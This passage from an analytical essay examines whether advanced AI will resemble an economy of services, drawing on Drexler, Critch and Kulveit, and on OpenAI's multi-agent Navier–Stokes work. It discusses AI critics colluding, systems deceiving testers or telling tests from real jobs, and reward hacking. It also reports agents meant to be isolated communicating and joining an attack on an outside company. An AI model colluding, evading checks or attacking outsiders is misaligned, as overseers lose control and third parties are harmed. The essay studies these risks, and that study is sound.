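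Barnett still expected specialisation, because a general model costs more to run than a smaller one that does a single job. A specialised version is worth making only if people will use it often enough. If it costs $100,000 to make and saves a cent per use, it pays for itself after ten million uses. Translation would easily reach that number, but a job that comes up a few hundred times a year wouldn't. On this reasoning, specialised services would handle common tasks and general models the rest. Barnett also thought that some jobs, such as running a company, might need so much general ability that a specialised version would make no sense.

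In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader thought Barnett was still giving Drexler too much credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system. The reader replied that all the copies of ChatGPT had the same memories, much the same values and no rival factions. Everyone had always expected AI systems to be copied, the reader argued, so a million copies of one model shouldn't count as a million AIs. The reader added that Drexler had described separate parts that people could combine, and "instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models."

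Barnett agreed that identical copies were a significant point against Drexler, but not that they acted as one entity. He said GPT-4 behaved like a bounded service: it didn't plot with its other copies to achieve long-term goals, and its values could vary with its instructions. The reader thought this was mainly because of how OpenAI chose to sell it, and expected more agent-like systems to follow. The reader also said Drexler would be vindicated if the biggest models were adapted into millions of different versions owned by different companies.

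It matters who owns the models and who decides what they will do. Another commenter distinguished three possibilities. The AI itself could find uses for its abilities, the company that trained it could find them, or other businesses could buy access and find their own uses, which is the only one of the three arrangements that is much like a market.

### A market or a single firm

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that he thinks of future AI as "an automated organization" that does science, engineering and manufacturing (quoted in Willison, 2023). Such an organisation could have thousands of AI workers without being an economy. In a market, services have different owners and aims, and trade at prices that nobody sets centrally. A team of copies of one AI can have a single owner who tells them all what to work on.

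The best example so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents all ran on one internal model, which OpenAI upgraded along the way. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

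OpenAI's agents were at first working on several famous problems. Then nearly 100 of them solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new result. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents had their answer 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put the proof into computer-checkable form.

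OpenAI managed the agents as a firm manages its staff. It moved them between projects, and they didn't buy anything from each other. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The groups tried rival approaches, as competing firms would, but competing firms would have had good reason to keep their best ideas secret. OpenAI could share each group's ideas with the others without losing anything, which is one of the advantages Dai expected a company of copies to have.

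The agents seem to have needed little coordination. While working on Navier–Stokes, they wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, roughly half a novel. But mathematics suits this way of working unusually well, because agents can try many approaches separately and a computer can check the final proof. A headquarters running a whole economy would have no comparable way to check its decisions.

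OpenAI doesn't report what a single agent could have done with the same computation, so it is hard to say how much the teamwork contributed beyond speed. It certainly made the work much faster, since one agent would have needed to produce about 410,000 tokens a second to write as much in 88 hours. The speed was also expensive. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

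Limited evidence suggests that a team of agents doesn't fix weaknesses in the model they share. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both attempts. R&D World reports that one agent stopped seven hours before its deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours that it couldn't use.

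The researchers then repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes Ultra as a mode that delegates work. Nearly every failure recurred. This was one rerun and not a controlled comparison, but the result is what one would expect if the failures came from a lack of judgement shared by every copy of the model. In a market, a buyer could at least turn to a supplier with different weaknesses.

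Models keep getting better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The more of a big job a single agent can finish, the less often anyone will need to divide it among separate services.

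## What the analogy implies for control and alignment

However AI developers divide the work, people need a way to make sure the results serve them. In an economy, this control comes partly from outside the supplier. Customers leave bad suppliers, rivals offer something better and regulators inspect, all without needing to understand how the supplier's staff think. If advanced AI resembles an economy, people might be able to control it in similar ways.

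### Customers instead of principals

The difficulty for a principal who hires an agent is that the agent usually knows more about the job. A homeowner can't tell whether the roof really needs replacing, or whether the builder put cheap materials under the tiles. The usual remedies are to inspect the work, pay for results and threaten to go elsewhere. Suppose a builder saves c by cutting a corner, the owner notices with probability p, and the discovery costs the builder future work worth v. Honest work pays when:

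pv > c

If c is 100 and v is 2,000, the owner has to notice more than 5% of the time.

Hadshar and TJ prefer to see people as customers of AI services. A customer doesn't have to tell the supplier how to do the job, and can choose among several suppliers. This works well when customers can judge what they bought. A translation service that garbles menus will lose its users. But a patient who recovers after taking a drug doesn't know whether the drug was necessary, and changing doctors won't answer that question. For services like this, p stays close to zero however many suppliers there are. Many of the jobs people most want very capable AI to do, such as designing drugs or advising governments, are of this kind. Hadshar and TJ are probably right to doubt that customers and principals are very different.

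The prospect of losing money helps to keep builders honest, but an AI service may not care about money. The loss falls instead on its developer, who can retrain or withdraw it. Competition then works by selecting whatever customers keep choosing. A developer can also give an AI service the same job a thousand times, or slip in jobs with known answers, which raises p far above what an employer could manage with a human builder. This helps only if the service can't tell a test from a real job.

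Economists who study these problems also tend to assume that courts can enforce the contract, so their theory offers little help when the contract can't be enforced, as when a builder is strong enough to take the homeowner's house.

### Services that check other services

A customer who can't judge a drug design could pay a security service to check it for faults. Drexler points out that engineers already ask for independent reviews, compare rival proposals and have one team attack another's design. He expects these methods to keep working with superintelligent systems.

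This works only if the services don't collude, and Drexler argues that collusion is fragile. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and suggests designs that favour the conditions that make it harder.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Have several different systems propose answers |
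| A plan that survives some defections | A plan that fails if anyone defects | Add critics, any one of which can expose a false answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Set proposers and critics against each other |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Use fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next |
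| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Give each system only the information its task needs |

Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of exposing a false answer. If ten critics work independently, the chance that they all miss it or keep quiet is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the ten are copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could be as high as 70%, the same as with a single critic. The argument therefore depends on having diverse critics, which is harder when a few general-purpose models do most of the work.

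Relying on a single objector also produces false alarms. If ten independent critics each wrongly object to 5% of good answers, about 40% of good answers will draw at least one objection, and somebody has to decide which objections to believe. Sometimes this is easy, as when a critic points to a faulty step in a proof. But a person who couldn't judge the drug design may not be able to judge the criticism either.

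Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems with almost no outside contact infer that others like them exist and collude on that basis. He argues that systems this clever would also infer that there are systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors, and would see that deception was risky. This is reasonable if the systems are different and separate. In August 2026, however, METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that many had joined an attack on an outside company.

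Developers have to choose and maintain Drexler's conditions, and they often have good commercial reasons not to. For example, OpenAI's agents shared a model and exchanged ideas, which helped them with Navier–Stokes but would also make collusion easier.

### Connections that people can read

Hadshar and TJ suggest that modularity could help with interpretability, or understanding how an AI system produces its results. If a job is divided among twenty services, people might be able to read what passes between them, even though each service is still a black box. If a bank's system wrongly turns down a loan, for example, an auditor could check whether the error first appeared in the credit report, the estimate of income or the final decision.

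Drexler adds that developers can test the parts separately. Testing a component that predicts whether people would approve of a plan gives clearer results when the component is on its own than when it is part of a system with its own goals, because that system might have a reason to deceive its testers. Developers can also limit a component's size and the information it receives and retains without understanding how it works inside.

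As Hadshar and TJ say, modularity makes AI easier to interpret only if humans can read the connections between modules. Services that communicate in English are easy to follow, at least on the surface. But services that developers train together might work better if they exchanged long lists of numbers. Hadshar and TJ mention one reason for hope, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different intelligent systems tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is organised. If the hypothesis is true, people might recognise the concepts AI systems use.

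Drexler describes a suggestive case from Google's multilingual translation systems, in which one part turns a sentence into numbers and another turns those numbers into a sentence in the target language. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar numbers, largely regardless of language. This is encouraging, but translation depends on preserving meaning, so translation systems are among the most likely to represent meaning in their numbers.

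There may also be too many messages for people to read. Reading all of the Navier–Stokes agents' messages, at one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, would take more than 900 days. People would have to rely on other AI services to read most of the messages, and would then need to know whether to trust those services.

### Services that people like too much

Even a market that responds perfectly to what people choose can harm them, because sellers influence the choices. In 2019 Drexler warned about AI services that are "detrimental, yet welcomed by their targets". Companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to surround people with opinions they found comfortable. He thought attempts to limit the damage might raise intractable questions about values and policy, because people welcome these services.

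Hadshar and TJ's comparison with reward hacking partly holds. In reward hacking, a system scores well on its measure of success without achieving the intended goal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no mess might cover the camera. A news service that keeps people reading by making them anxious looks similar, if reading time was meant to measure usefulness.

The designers of a robot that covers its camera will want to fix it, but the owners of an addictive news service may be content, because they wanted reading time all along. The service is reward hacking only from the reader's point of view. Addictive services are harder to deal with in one respect, because a developer who stops a robot from covering its camera has a better product to sell, while one who makes a news service less addictive may lose readers to a rival.

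As a partial remedy for services that give advice, Drexler would train them on how well an action turns out if the client takes it, without rewarding them for getting the client to take it. Suppose that a dull recommendation is worth 10 to a client who has a 50% chance of accepting it, and an exciting one is worth 6 but has a 90% chance. A service trained on actual results earns 5 on average for the dull advice and 5.4 for the exciting advice, so it learns to give the exciting advice. A service trained on the value of its advice if followed earns 10 for the dull advice and 6 for the exciting advice, so it learns to give the dull advice. But clients also choose their advisers, and Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

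### Companies that trade without people

Hadshar and TJ assume in their analogy that an economy serves human needs, at least to some extent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how an economy could stop doing so without anyone intending it.

Andrew Critch's story of the production web begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that let it run more of the business outcompete the rest, which then have to do the same. Largely automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other. Human banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. People receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees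 that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies, and stricter countries give way or fall behind. The ending is the same in both. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads. He concludes that fixing one AI system or one company might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. The version with looser rules is a particular problem for the idea of using security services as regulators, because the regulators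 in it don't prevent the same ending.

A later reviewer considered the post among the most important on AI risk but objected that Critch portrays much of the economy as always making the most efficient change. The reviewer argued that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel.

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy thought the disaster came from ordinary misalignment, because the management software wasn't doing what its owners wanted. Paul Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't tell them what was going on, or put as much effort into securing their oxygen as into building factories. Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AI systems to act too fast for such conversations, to keep up with other companies whose boards had done the same. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, and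 points out that a number very close to 1, such as 0.9999, becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. This is a fair warning about small errors, but it assumes that they accumulate without being corrected.

Another commenter challenged Christiano's starting point, arguing that companies already try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. For example, a company can become more valuable while poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

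Christiano's main reply was about speed. If selfish companies win because they reinvest everything, while people also spend some of their income on living well, how fast do people lose? Christiano supposed that the average saving rate was 99% and that a person saved 95%, and said that the person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The real figure is smaller. If growth is proportional to saving, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction s grows by a factor of:

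10,000^(s/0.99)

For a 95% saver this is about 6,900, so the person's share falls by about 31%. Halving that share would take roughly 28-million-fold growth. Christiano's point is therefore stronger than he presented it, but it depends heavily on the saving rate.

| Saving rate | Growth in wealth | Share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

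Christiano put the current global saving rate at only 25%. He thought people would need to consume very little of such a rich economy's output to live safely and well, and that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the difference at stake. This is persuasive for people who own something to invest, but a person who lives on wages and owns nothing gets no benefit from the 10,000-fold growth if the wages disappear.

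### An economy that doesn't need workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) agree that the economy broadly serves people today, but they think this is largely because it depends on their work and spending. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people wages and then compete to sell them things. People can also steer the economy deliberately, for example through strikes and boycotts, but most of their influence comes from ordinary work and shopping.

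If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers with AI even if no AI is plotting anything. Companies can copy AI workers, and don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions for them. Just expecting automation can speed it up. If young people think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have more reason to automate the work.

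The result might look like prosperity for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the last row of the saving table, for example, people are ten times richer but have a thousandth of their former share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment through things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rises 10,000-fold along with the economy, somebody who is ten times richer can afford only a thousandth as much land as before.

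Governments could tax AI companies and give the money to everyone, but a state that depends on those taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could spend some of their wealth on influencing it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual human disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with them and finds all the known options horrible.

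If the economy serves people because it depends on their work, its past record is weak evidence that it would keep serving them once it no longer depended on that work. This is a more serious problem for Hadshar and TJ's analogy than the production web, because it doesn't require companies to pursue strange goals.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also questions the premise, suggesting that the real danger may be capitalism rather than AI. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". On this view, the economy doesn't serve people well even now, while it still needs their labour. But the two accounts agree about what would happen if AI replaced most workers.

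AI might not replace human workers. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the forecast of collapsing wages to a model by the economists Korinek and Suh. Wages collapse in the version where useful tasks can only get so complex, because AI eventually does them all. In another version there is no such limit, and people keep their share of income, at least initially, by moving on to harder tasks. The disagreement is then about whether people will keep finding valuable work that AI can't yet do.

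Keeping a job may not be enough, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from AI alone. Such a team might win because it is faster or cheaper, even if its work doesn't reflect human values very well. Wages could then hold up for years while people had less and less say in what their work was for.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist a gradual slide into catastrophe. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, the prospect of advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

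This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that the means of resistance weaken together. A general strike, for example, is a threat only if the economy needs its workers. If they are right, opposition would have to come early. Jedlička's idea that people react to the expectation of AI makes early opposition more likely, but it doesn't show who would win.

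### Institutions for AI agents

Human markets rely on institutions that took centuries to build, and many of these depend on courts being able to find the person responsible for a harm. This is difficult with AI agents, which people can copy, alter or delete in seconds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a legal entity called an A-corp, which would have human owners and its own assets. An injured customer could sue the A-corp for what its AI agents did.

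One objection is that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems control a large part of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that the returns from automating human work will flow somewhere anyway. That is true, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about where they flow. Human ownership is a better answer, since owners have no natural reason to let an A-corp spend its money on an AI's private goals. It would keep income flowing to people who own A-corps, but not to anyone else.

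Liability also wouldn't remove the competitive pressure in Critch's stories. Critch favours mechanisms that help companies and countries cooperate, and approves of Clark and Hadfield's proposal that regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, so that regulation can keep up with the technology. The security services in Drexler's model could compete in this way. But if AI companies could choose their own regulator, many would prefer a lenient one, so governments would still have to set the standard and check that regulators met it. Similarly, an A-corp's owners would need to notice when its AI was pursuing a goal of its own, even though the AI would know far more about the business than they did.
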